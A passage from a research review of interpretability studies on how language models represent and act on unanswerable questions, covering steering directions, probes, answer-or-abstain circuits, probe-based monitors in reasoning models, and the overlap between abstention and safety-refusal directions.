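The directions were nevertheless almost perpendicular. At the layers where each worked best, their cosine similarities were between 0.09 and 0.19, or angles of 79 to 85 degrees. They still overlapped more than expected by chance, since the similarity between a random direction and an abstention direction in this model is typically within about 0.02 of zero.

A small overlap between directions can matter if the addition is large. The main results used additions of length 16, so an addition along one direction also moves the state by up to 16 × 0.19, or about 3, along another. This may be enough to change some replies, since Itai and colleagues saw noticeable effects from additions much smaller than 16.

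Steering with the direction for harmful requests affected replies to ambiguous questions, but the ambiguity direction hardly affected replies to harmful requests. Overlap alone can't explain this difference, because cosine similarity is the same both ways. Safety refusals may be harder to change. Without steering, the model declined every harmful request in the test, so a small effect from steering may not have been enough to change its replies.

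The experiment covered only Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B. The test questions came from the same procedure as the questions that defined the directions, so the results give little indication of how the directions would behave on questions from other sources.

### A shared direction from three benchmarks

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for the shared part directly. They computed directions from SQuAD 2.0, UMWP and FalseQA, using about 500 questions from each, and scaled all three to length 1. Their shared direction is the vector *v* of length 1 that best matches the three directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃, in the sense of maximising

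(*v* · *d*₁)² + (*v* · *d*₂)² + (*v* · *d*₃)²

The three directions had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.57 with one another, and the shared direction accounted for 55% to 67% of their total squared length. The second figure adds little to the first. If all three pairs had the same similarity *c*, the share would be

(1 + 2*c*)/3

This is one third for unrelated directions and 60% when *c* = 0.4. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that any three directions have a best match of this kind, so they used steering to test whether their best match had a general effect.

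They first kept only the answerable questions that the model answered without steering and the unanswerable ones on which it abstained, so the abstention rates before steering were 0% and 100%. The table shows the rates with steering. The first two and last two rows cover the three datasets used to define the direction, while TriviaQA is a new dataset.

| Questions and change | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 3 12B |
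|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, shared direction added | 98% | 88% | 96% |
| Answerable, random direction added | 3% | 4% | 9% |
| TriviaQA, shared direction added | 88% | 91% | 93% |
| TriviaQA, random direction added | 6% | 13% | 1% |
| Unanswerable, shared direction subtracted | 10% | 22% | 19% |
| Unanswerable, random direction subtracted | 64% | 80% | 58% |

The shared direction had a strong effect in both tests. The random direction also removed a fifth to two fifths of the abstentions on unanswerable questions, which suggests that many of those abstentions were easy to disrupt.

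Nearly all the abstentions in the first and third rows were mistakes, because the questions had answers. For example, one TriviaQA question asks who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra). With the shared direction added, Llama replied that there was no record of any such person, and Qwen said the question had a false premise. Qwen often rejected a question's premise but still offered an answer, and it withheld an answer completely in only 28% of cases on the three original datasets.

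Each direction also produced a reason for not answering that suited its own dataset. Lim and colleagues gave Llama a passage about a research network that installed fast links in 1999, and asked what the network installed that year. With the SQuAD direction added, the model responded that the text had no such information. With the UMWP direction, it called the question too vague, and with the FalseQA direction, it responded that this might be a trick question about a network that didn't exist.

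### Abstaining from small talk

Lim and colleagues next tested adding the shared direction on 50 prompts from each of four new sources. Abstention rose from 0–44% to 88–98% on subjective questions, ambiguous questions and questions about recent events. But it also rose from 8–14% to 64–90% on openings for casual conversation, which have no missing answer to detect. Llama normally replied to "Hey man, what's up?" with "Not much, just here to help", but with the direction added it responded that there was no earlier conversation or context.

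Lim and colleagues conclude that the direction may represent withholding in general. They call it dominant but not universal, because each benchmark's direction also has a component specific to that benchmark. Weaker steering might have affected fewer of the small-talk prompts, since they had chosen a strength that produced nearly as much abstention on answerable questions as possible.

### Do the probe and steering results conflict?

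Both studies tested Qwen3.5-9B. A probe trained on its hidden states for SelfAware questions did slightly worse than guessing on SUM. Yet steering the model with a direction computed without any SelfAware questions raised its abstention on SelfAware's subjective questions from 24% to 92%. These results are compatible because the two methods need not rely on the same signal. A probe relies on a difference between answerable and unanswerable questions, which may be specific to one cause of unanswerability. Steering works if it pushes the model toward withholding an answer, whatever the cause.

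An invented model shows how both results could arise. Its hidden state has three numbers:

- The first rises by 2 when a maths problem omits a quantity.
- The second rises by 2 when nobody knows the answer.
- The third represents withholding and rises by 1 in either case.

All three numbers otherwise average zero and vary randomly across questions, with a standard deviation of 1. The model abstains when the third number exceeds 3.

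Subtracting averages gives the direction (2, 0, 1) for maths and (0, 2, 1) for questions nobody can answer. Their cosine similarity is 0.2. On maths problems, the maths direction has an AUROC of 0.94, while the other direction reaches only 0.62 because the two overlap only in the weak third number.

Without steering, the model abstains on only 2% of unanswerable questions. Adding either direction at length 10 raises the third number by 10/√5, or about 4.5. The model then abstains on 99% of unanswerable questions and 93% of answerable ones. So a model with mostly separate signals for each cause can respond to steering along any of those signals' directions, even if a probe trained on one cause works poorly on the others.

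In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in three real models. They computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of declined request, including incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities and several kinds of harmful request. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular.

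Yet adding any of the directions had much the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, the direction for incomplete requests made the model decline 92% of the prompts it should have declined and 94% of those it should have answered. Across all 11 directions and three models, the models handled between 47.5% and 53.5% of prompts correctly, when declining every prompt would score 50%. The replies differed in style. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the direction for indeterminate questions led the model to stress that answering was impossible.

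Sparse features offered a possible explanation. Joad and colleagues found a small set that was active across all kinds of declined request, and many others that were specific to one or a few kinds. They read the features at the token just before the reply, when the model may already be set to decline, so the features could reflect the act of declining more than the recognition of a reason to decline.

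Removing directions gave different results from adding them. After removal of the direction for incomplete requests, the models answered only 0% to 18% of the prompts they had previously declined, compared with 70% to 87% after removal of a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds. Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to make a model decline, while removing it tests whether the model needs it to decline. Several directions could each be enough even if none were necessary.

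The invented model assumes that the kinds share only the act of withholding, which leaves out some of the evidence. After word cues were removed, the SelfAware probes in three of the models that Kamiński and colleagues tested ranked SUM problems well above chance. Some of their probes also worked about as well across maths and passages as within a single dataset. The labels recorded whether a question was answerable, regardless of how the model would have replied, so these results suggest that recognition partly overlaps too. The extent of the overlap is unclear, because Kamiński and colleagues ran no steering, and Lim and colleagues tested their shared direction by steering, not as a detector.

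Using one direction for both purposes would give a clearer answer. Researchers could use it to score unanswerable questions that the model answers anyway. If the direction represents only withholding an answer, these questions should score about the same as answerable ones. If it represents a general recognition that something is missing, they should score higher.

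## If the signal is there, why does the model still answer?

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often answers questions that a probe can identify as unanswerable from the model's hidden states. On SelfAware, a probe reading the hidden state at the last token of the prompt reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on answerable and unanswerable questions) of 97.4% by about layer 15 of 32. Yet the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

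An abstention rate isn't directly comparable to a balanced accuracy, but the gap remains when the model's replies are also scored by balanced accuracy. The model abstained on 27.4% of the answerable questions, slightly more often than on the unanswerable ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 48.5%, no better than chance. These rates are rough because another small model labelled the replies and a person checked only 15 of the labels.

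A stronger signal didn't make abstention more likely either. The unanswerable questions that the model answered lay slightly further toward the unanswerable side, along a direction computed by subtracting averages, than those it declined (1.82 versus 1.47 units, with a spread of more than 1 in each group). This may be because the most typical unanswerable questions in SelfAware are philosophical ones, which invite discussion.

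This experiment can't explain the gap. It involved no steering, and the wording of SelfAware's questions largely reveals whether they are answerable, so the probe may have partly detected philosophical wording rather than unanswerability. Models may have learned to lean toward answering because tests reward guessing, but that doesn't tell us where inside a model the decision goes wrong.

### The choice of a first word

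In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026), Vy Nguyen and colleagues looked for the decision to answer or abstain inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using KUQ, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue.

Before a model writes its first token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Nguyen and colleagues collected 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "I" (as in "I don't know"). They counted every other token as the start of an answer and defined

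margin = score of the best answering token − score of the best abstaining token

A positive margin means that the model leans toward answering. On one of KUQ's unanswerable questions, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 and answered. Its most likely answering token was about 26 times (*e*^3.25) as probable as its most likely abstaining token. Across all the models and datasets, the sign of the margin matched the model's behavior in 97.6% of full replies.

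The margin contains some information about answerability, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.64 to 0.91 and averaged 0.81. But it was positive, favoring an answer, on 27% of the unanswerable questions, and negative, favoring abstention, on about 29% of the answerable ones. The title *Why Language Models Hallucinate Instead of Abstaining* describes only the first kind of error. On MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B leaned toward declining 74% of the questions it should have answered and toward answering only 1.6% of those it should have declined. These models separate the two kinds of question poorly at the point of decision, and whether they lean too far toward answering or declining depends on the dataset.

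### Splitting the margin into parts

A model builds its final hidden state by addition. Each layer has a set of attention heads and a block called an MLP, which processes each token's state separately, and each of these components adds its output to the running state. If we hold the model's final rescaling step fixed, the margin is a sum too:

margin = constant + *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ

Each *v* is one component's contribution. A positive contribution favours answering, and a negative one favours abstaining.

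One question in KUQ, labeled an open research problem, asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B replied, "Yes, data sharing and patient engagement can improve MS monitoring." Its margin was +7.94, and the MLP in layer 19 alone contributed +8.27. The MLPs in layer 21 and the last layer contributed −2.29 and −2.73, which was not enough to reverse the decision.

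A large contribution to one margin doesn't show that a component matters in general. To find those that do, Nguyen and colleagues picked 72 to 87 promising components in each model and gave each one a gate, a dial that scales its output from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They then set the gates in three phases:

1. Adjust all the gates together so that the margin rises on answerable questions and falls on unanswerable ones.
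2. Starting from those settings, add pressure to open every gate. If a component's gate stays below 0.5 anyway, label the component abstention-promoting.
3. Return to the settings from the first phase and add pressure to close every gate. If a component's gate stays above 0.5 anyway, label the component answer-promoting.

Gates that only follow the pressure belong to components that don't matter for the decision. The researchers repeated the procedure from ten random starting points and kept the components that had the same role in at least eight runs. Across models, these components made up a median of 5.2% of attention heads and MLPs, ranging from 2.0% in Gemma 3 12B to 11.8% in Gemma 3 4B.

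The answering components tended to come earlier than the abstaining ones, outnumbering them by at least 1.4 to 1 in the first 60% of the layers in all ten models. The running total of the contributions rose through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model was about to abstain correctly or answer an unanswerable question. It then dropped sharply if the model was about to abstain, but kept rising for a while if it was about to answer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models build up a commitment to answer and then correct it too late and too weakly.

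### Problems with the late-correction account

A component labelled abstention-promoting does not necessarily detect a missing answer. The procedure closes a component's gate when the component raises the margin more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues describe a component that adds 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. The procedure would label it abstention-promoting, even though it favours answering in both cases.

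Experiments that removed components support this concern. Removing the abstaining components lowered the margin's AUROC by only 0.03 on average, while removing the answering components lowered it by 0.17. The components labelled as promoting answers therefore seem to hold most of the circuit's useful information about answerability. Removing them also made the models abstain less, the opposite of what their label implies. Of the test questions, 31.7% flipped from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% flipped the other way.

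The amplification tests fit the components' names better. When the researchers multiplied the outputs of the answering components by up to 3, the model declined 21.0% of answerable questions, down from 32.0%. When they did the same to the abstaining components, it answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%. Each change increased the opposite kind of error by about 10 to 12 percentage points.

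The effects diverged at multipliers of 10 to 1,000. Amplifying the answering components nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining components didn't eliminate wrongful answers. At 1,000, the rate of wrongful answers had returned to within about two points of its starting value in eight of the ten models. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the abstaining components are too weak to guarantee abstention.

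The results could also come from how the margin is defined. At a multiplier of 1,000, one component's output is far larger than everything else in the hidden state, and the model may no longer produce sensible text. Every token outside the list of 17 counts as answering, so a garbled first token would too. Damage to the model would then push the results toward "answering" no matter which components caused it, which might also explain the surprising result from removing the answering components. Results at smaller multipliers are better evidence because they involve less damage.

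Effects on the margin may not carry over to full replies either. The 97.6% agreement came from models running normally, but a model pushed into opening with an abstention often goes on to answer, as Kazei found in Qwen3-1.7B. Gemma 2 2B completed 87% of its abstentions after a push larger than the hidden state, but only 30% to 40% after smaller pushes.

### A policy built on the circuit

Because a sum can lose information that its parts contain, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the separate contributions of the 16 to 64 components in each model's circuit, plus a few summary statistics. The network estimates the probability that a question is answerable, and the system abstains when that probability falls below a threshold set on validation data.

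Averaged over ten models and three datasets, the policy made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. The over-abstention rate fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Some of the gain came from tuning the policy's threshold while the margin's was fixed at zero, but AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also rose from 0.78 to 0.86. The choice of components mattered, since a policy trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit had an AUROC of only 0.76. HaMI, a detector trained on whole hidden states, came closest to the policy, with an AUROC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 79.2%. Semantic entropy was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.53.

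Half of the questions were unanswerable, so it's possible to work out both kinds of error from the published accuracy and recall:

| | Unanswerable but answered, margin | Unanswerable but answered, policy | Answerable but declined, margin | Answerable but declined, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% | 26% | 47% | 19% |
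| Average | 30% | 24% | 32% | 13% |

The policy mostly restores answers that the model would have withheld. It greatly reduces answers to unanswerable questions only on KUQ, where wording alone separates answerable from unanswerable questions well. On MuSiQue, it lets through more than twice as many answers to unanswerable questions as the margin does. The policy may still be worthwhile for users who were getting far too many abstentions, but it does little to prevent invented answers.

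Without retraining, the policy also beat the margin by an average of 6.9 percentage points of accuracy on two new datasets, SelfAware and HotpotQA (multi-step questions about supplied documents).

Some of the errors it corrects are debatable. In another of the paper's examples, a passage about a Scottish election says that many of Labour's key figures were not returned to parliament. The SQuAD 2.0 question is "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" Ministral 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return. The study counts this as a failure to abstain, although the reply corrects the question's false premise. The example also fits the late-correction account poorly. The circuit's contributions summed to −5.22, in favour of abstaining, but the margin was +1.37, so the push toward answering came from outside the circuit.

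### Reasoning models that see the problem

Reasoning models write out their working, so researchers can look there too. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Yi Liu and colleagues at Nanjing University gave unsolvable problems from SUM to five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They prompted the models to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing.

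Liu and colleagues sorted the responses into three types:

- *Correct abstention.* One problem uses an operation, ⊗, without defining it, and the model replies that it can't compute the result.
- *Hallucinated answer.* The model fills the gap itself. In a problem about buying an appliance, it adds a $9.99 handling charge that the question never mentions.
- *Cognitive fixation.* The model goes round in circles until it reaches the limit of 10,000 tokens, often after writing that the problem may lack information.

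To test whether the failing models could recognise the flaw, the researchers interrupted circular reasoning wherever the model wrote "wait", and other reasoning at paragraph breaks, and made the model give a final answer immediately. The models correctly abstained in more than half of the fixation cases and in a smaller share of the cases that had ended in hallucinated answers. When asked at the same points to explain why the problem was unanswerable, they often gave the right reason.

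The second test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the request tells the model that the problem is unanswerable. A model that finds the flaw after being told there is one may not have noticed it on its own. The study also reports no comparison with solvable problems, where a model might have invented a flaw just as readily.

Liu and colleagues also trained probes on activations from the models' reasoning and averaged the probes' predictions over all the tokens so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and passed 80% in most models by the end. This suggests that the hidden state lacks some of the information when the question ends and gains it while the model works, as we'd expect when a problem's flaw only appears during a calculation. But by then the model may have written "the problem lacks information", and the probe could be detecting those words.

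Even when the failing models produced "I don't know" at a stopping point, they gave it a lower probability than the models that went on to abstain did. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the problem but lack the confidence to act on it.

### Interrupting the reasoning

Their remedy uses the probe as a monitor. At the end of each segment of reasoning, the probe estimates how likely the problem is to be unanswerable. If the estimate passes a threshold (0.6 for SUM and 0.5 for UMWP), the system inserts an instruction that warns of possible missing information, forbids assumptions and tells the model to stop and write "I don't know" if it depends on any. It also makes the model finish early. The table shows results on SUM before and after:

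| Model | Abstained | Invented an answer | Never finished | Solvable problems right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 28% → 16% | 55% → 23% | 62% → 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 25% → 15% | 54% → 11% | 70% → 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 25% → 16% | 38% → 10% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 17% → 12% | 36% → 12% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 18% → 10% | 28% → 12% | 67% → 65% |

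The gains in abstention are large, with little loss of accuracy. The models also used 31% to 54% fewer tokens on the unsolvable problems. But about three quarters of the extra abstentions replaced reasoning that had never finished, and only a quarter replaced invented answers. On UMWP's easier problems, where the models usually finished, abstention rose by 7 to 30 points.

Much of the intervention's benefit comes from the instruction. When Liu and colleagues kept the early exit but left out the instruction, all five models invented more answers on SUM than with no intervention. They didn't test inserting the instruction into every problem without a monitor, so we can't tell how much the probe's selectivity contributes.

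A simpler monitor can replace the probe by prompting the model for an answer at each "wait" and intervening if it replies "I don't know". Its average abstention rate on SUM was 61%, compared with 73% for the probe, and its accuracy on solvable problems was slightly lower. On UMWP with Qwen3-8B, it matched or beat the probe's abstention rate, but its accuracy was almost four points lower. The probe therefore provides some information beyond what the model writes when asked, though it needed 2,000 labelled pairs of problems for training and has only been tried on maths.

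### How often is acting the problem?

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates two failures that an abstention rate combines. A model may never notice that information is missing, or it may notice and answer anyway. The researchers used a language model to judge from the reasoning whether the tested model had noticed that information was missing.

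After ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with missing premises, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognised the gap in 77.8% of cases and abstained in 63.6%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the figures were 64.7% and 52.7%. If the models abstained only when they recognised the gap, the Qwen3 model missed it in about 22% of cases and recognised it but still answered in about 14%. For the DeepSeek model, these figures were about 35% and 12%, so both models missed the gap more often than they recognised it and answered anyway.

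*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) gives a clear example of the failure to act. A model's reasoning concludes that the best approach is to request more details and even drafts the question, but its final answer assumes that the equation has equal roots.

Gu and colleagues trained models to write a verdict before attempting a solution, and to stop if the verdict was "unanswerable". The training rewarded replies that agreed with the verdict, penalised abstaining on solvable problems and slightly favoured shorter responses when a model had wrongly answered. After training, the models nearly always abstained when they had recognised missing information. So training can make a model act on the verdict it has written, although a correct verdict still depends on noticing that information is missing. It is a separate question whether models lack an internal connection between recognising missing information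 and abstaining, similar to the one they have for safety refusals.

### Does the model know that it can't answer?

Liu and colleagues describe models that "err knowingly", and many papers use similar language. The strongest evidence for this view comes from probes that succeed on cases the model gets wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right value from the final hidden state in 73.9% of the trials where the model had chosen a wrong one, about 37 times the chance rate. The task did not involve answerability, but the result shows that a model can have the right information available when it makes a mistake.

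A probe can detect a signal that the model's output doesn't reflect if the two depend on different directions in the hidden state. The probe learns its direction from labelled examples, while the model's choice between two tokens depends only on the direction given by the difference between those tokens' output weights. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes this mismatch during the training of Pythia-6.9B, whose hidden states encoded whether a subject was singular or plural before the model's output reflected it. The output improved once training had aligned the two directions.

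*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) points out that a model can choose wrongly even when its output contains information about whether a question is answerable. Suppose a model always gives "answer" a score of 5, and gives "abstain" a score of 4 on unanswerable questions and 1 on answerable ones. It never abstains, yet its "abstain" scores separate the two kinds of question perfectly. Adding 2 to every "abstain" score would make it abstain on all the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones. Calling this hidden knowledge would be misleading, because the fault is a badly placed threshold.

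Some reported gaps may be partly of this kind. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe separated hazardous from harmless medical cases in Qwen 2.5 7B with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's replies detected only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts these figures to get a gap of 53 points. But AUROC covers all thresholds and both kinds of case, whereas 45.1% is the detection rate for hazardous cases at one threshold. A high threshold for flagging hazards could produce a low detection rate even if the replies drew on a very good signal.

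Other results suggest that hidden states often add little to the output. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed hidden-state directions for right and wrong answers in 12 models and compared them with the best of several ways of scoring the model's output. On three tests of knowledge, the output scores did better in all 36 comparisons, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. But on TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt people into repeating misconceptions, the directions did better in 11 of the 12 models. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding hidden states to output-side information raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06.

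There is also contrary evidence from three open models that answered factual questions from memory. Scores based on their hidden states ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than their output probabilities did. In some cases, these scores ranked the answers perfectly even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts. All of this evidence concerns whether an answer is correct, and the output may be a worse guide to whether a question has an answer at all.

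Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested exactly that with five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. On SelfAware, classifiers trained on the model's confidence in its answer had AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.67, while probes reached 0.97 to 0.99. Because the wording of SelfAware's questions inflates such figures, Wagner turned to CREPE, where the questions with false premises and the sound ones come from the same online forum:

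| Signal | AUROC on CREPE |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.50–0.58 |
| Words of the question | 0.59 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Trained probe | 0.69–0.73 |
| Direction from subtracting averages | 0.74–0.78 |

The hidden state still beat every alternative, so the signal reflects more than wording. But it is much weaker than the SelfAware figures suggest, and a model that relied on it would make many mistakes.

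Even a strong, genuine signal might not affect the reply. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example from image models trained to count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the tokens for the objects, but replacing those tokens' states didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. For unanswerable questions, the evidence that models use the signal is mixed. Slobodkin and colleagues found that removing the direction from Flan-UL2 reduced its abstentions, so that model did rely on it to some extent.

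Researchers can avoid some of the confusion by defining "encodes". *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) says that a hidden state encodes an answer only if a probe recovers the answer, gives the opposite result when a small edit to the question reverses the right answer, and does better than controls such as a random direction. It adds that encoding in this sense isn't human-style understanding. The SelfAware probe on Llama 3.1 8B wasn't tested on the second condition, because SelfAware doesn't pair questions with edited versions that reverse the answer. Probes on SUM and on the paired version of MuSiQue come closer to meeting that condition.

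The word "knows" also suggests that a model could use the information when asked. Wagner tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on CREPE. Under an ordinary prompt, the model explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of the questions with no false premise. For instance, it wrongly claimed that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B did no better than chance, challenging 76% of the false premises and 78% of the questions without one.

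Wagner then used a probe to choose the 35% of questions that would get the instruction. Llama now challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions, compared with 26% and 20% when the same number of questions was chosen at random. The hidden state thus contained information that the instruction alone hadn't led the model to use. Llama still left more than half of the false premises unchallenged. Only about a quarter of CREPE's questions have a false premise, so roughly half of the challenges in ordinary use would be aimed at sound questions.

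## Is declining for lack of knowledge the same mechanism as refusing for safety?

Chat models decline many harmful requests, so training can evidently teach a model to decline a kind of request when it recognises one. If abstention uses the same internal mechanism, safety training might also teach models to abstain; otherwise, developers will have to train abstention separately. Any overlap would also mean that a change meant to affect one behaviour could disturb the other.

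Most studies of this question compute one direction for abstention and another for safety refusal, usually by subtracting average hidden states, and measure the angle between them. For directions *u* and *v*,

cosine = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Published values range from slightly below 0 to 0.79, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the studies count as abstention.

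### Impossible maths and code

Du and Hu studied prompts that break a formal rule, such as cot(−540°), the square root of −9 in the real numbers, or the eleventh item of a three-item list in Python. They made 800 pairs of maths prompts and 800 pairs of code prompts. Both prompts in a pair use the same operation, but only one has a valid result, and prompt length does not predict which.

The researchers tested 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they removed from every hidden state the 100 directions along which the states of answerable prompts varied most. They then took the difference between the average remaining states for impossible and answerable prompts. This "impossibility direction" separated the two kinds of prompt with a mean AUROC of 0.939, ranging from 0.841 to 0.993. Difficulty doesn't explain this, since the same method barely separated hard answerable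 problems from easy ones (AUROC 0.61).

The average combines very different results for different kinds of problem. In an earlier set of eight models, AUROC was 1.00 for sums of divergent series but only 0.67 to 0.87 for undefined trigonometric values, the category that includes cot(−540°). For inverses of singular matrices, it ranged from 0.55 to 0.96. A model may have to do some arithmetic to notice that a trigonometric value or matrix inverse is undefined, and it may not have finished by the end of the prompt.

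Du and Hu computed a safety-refusal direction from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Its mean cosine with the impossibility direction was 0.087, an angle of about 85 degrees. That similarity is higher than chance would give, but the two directions are far from aligned.

Harmful requests and maths problems differ in many ways besides the reason for declining, so Du and Hu also computed a direction from the models' behaviour on impossible prompts alone. They took the average state for prompts where the model acknowledged the impossibility, for example by calling the result undefined, and subtracted the average for prompts it answered anyway. This direction had a mean cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction and 0.08 with the safety-refusal direction. Both figures are rough because each group contained only 15 to 34 prompts.

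Du and Hu conclude that the models have a usable signal of impossibility, but that their trained mechanism for safety refusal isn't set up to use it. The models' replies suggest a further explanation, which is that a model can respond correctly to some impossible prompts without refusing. For example, "undefined" is the correct answer to cot(−540°). In the models Du and Hu examined most closely, none of the 50 impossible prompts in each test produced an explicit refusal such as "I cannot answer", yet the models acknowledged the problem in about half of all cases. The low cosine may therefore be weak evidence about questions on which a model has to say "I don't know".

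### What the removal step takes away

The mean cosine of 0.087 also depends on removing those 100 directions. When Du and Hu skipped this step, it rose to 0.240, and in Gemma 3 4B it reached 0.53 on maths and 0.78 on code.

For example, suppose a hidden state has three numbers, the impossibility direction is (1, 2, 0), and the safety-refusal direction is (1, 0, 2). Their cosine is 0.2, which comes entirely from the first number. If the first number also varies most among answerable prompts, the method removes it, and the cosine falls to 0.

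Removing the 100 directions could make the measured overlap with safety refusal more accurate, or it could discard real overlap. Du and Hu argue that the removed part reflects topic, format and sentence structure. But the paired prompts share most of those features, and the removed part alone separated impossible prompts from answerable ones with a mean AUROC of 0.890. It therefore contains a good deal of information about answerability, and some of the overlap may be real. The safety-refusal direction also separated impossible maths from answerable maths, with a mean AUROC of 0.834. Removing the 100 directions improves detection from 0.907 to 0.939, but that doesn't necessarily make the overlap measurement more accurate.

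### Steering towards "undefined"

Du and Hu steered four models along the impossibility direction. They added it on answerable prompts to see whether the model would start calling them invalid, and subtracted it on impossible prompts whose flaw the model had acknowledged, to see whether it would start answering. The table shows how many percentage points more replies changed than with a random direction, at the best of four strengths:

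| Model | Maths, added | Maths, subtracted | Code, added | Code, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

The direction therefore affects behaviour, though unevenly. Where the effect was small, stronger steering often produced garbled text before it changed many replies. Steering almost never produced explicit refusals, which suggests that the direction is not a general instruction to decline. On SQuAD 2.0 questions, adding a direction computed in the same way had a weaker effect of 4 to 24 points. Subtracting it revealed almost nothing, because the unsteered models had acknowledged a missing answer on at most four questions. None of these tests included harmful requests, so they can't show whether the impossibility direction influences safety refusals.

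The labels are another limitation. A language model helped assign them under written rules, and the first author checked uncertain cases but not every reply. One hard case is a reply that gives a definite result and then adds that such an expression raises an error, which the rules count as answering. A second pass that applied the rules strictly to Mistral's code replies rejected 10 of 37 apparent changes. Qwen3-8B's labels had no such second pass.

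### Base models have much the same angle

Safety training could have made the two directions less similar, so Du and Hu compared six chat models with base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet for chat or safety. On maths, the cosine between them was only 0.037 higher in the chat models on average, and the largest increase was 0.110. Base models also separated impossible from answerable maths problems with a mean AUROC of about 0.98.

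The signal of impossibility therefore seems to come mostly from learning to predict text. The comparison says less about refusal, because a base model seldom refuses anything. Its "safety-refusal" direction may represent only the difference between harmful and harmless text, which later training can turn into a reason to refuse. (For the base version of Llama 70B, Du and Hu had to use a stand-in direction because the model refused too rarely to confirm one.)

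### Requests that differ only in the reason for declining

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found much more overlap. They built 213 sets of four prompts with similar wording. One set of examples, from the instructions they gave the language model that wrote some of the prompts, asks for four phone numbers:

| Reason to decline | Should decline | Should answer |
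|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | A named neighbour | The building's management office |

For each row, subtracting the average state for the right-hand column from the average for the left-hand column gives one direction. The researchers computed these directions in Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and in a version of each that they had trained to decline for both reasons. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. It was 0.72 and 0.78 in two newer models, and 0.76 in one of those two on a separate collection of 125 sets.

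Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part and a specific part. If both directions have length 1 and their cosine is *c*, the shared part of each has length

√((1 + *c*)/2)

This is 0.92 when *c* = 0.70 and 0.95 when *c* = 0.79, matching the reported figures. The split restates the cosine, so it isn't additional evidence. Even two perpendicular directions would have a shared part of length 0.71 by this definition.

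Another analysis examined which words the directions make more likely. The shared part promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret" and suppressed "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy", and it became pronounced only in the last layers. Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to declining and then specifies why. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* describes nearly the opposite order for unanswerable questions, with an early push towards answering and a late correction. However, that paper included many questions that the models answered, while Son and colleagues analysed only prompts that the models declined.

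### Unequal transfer

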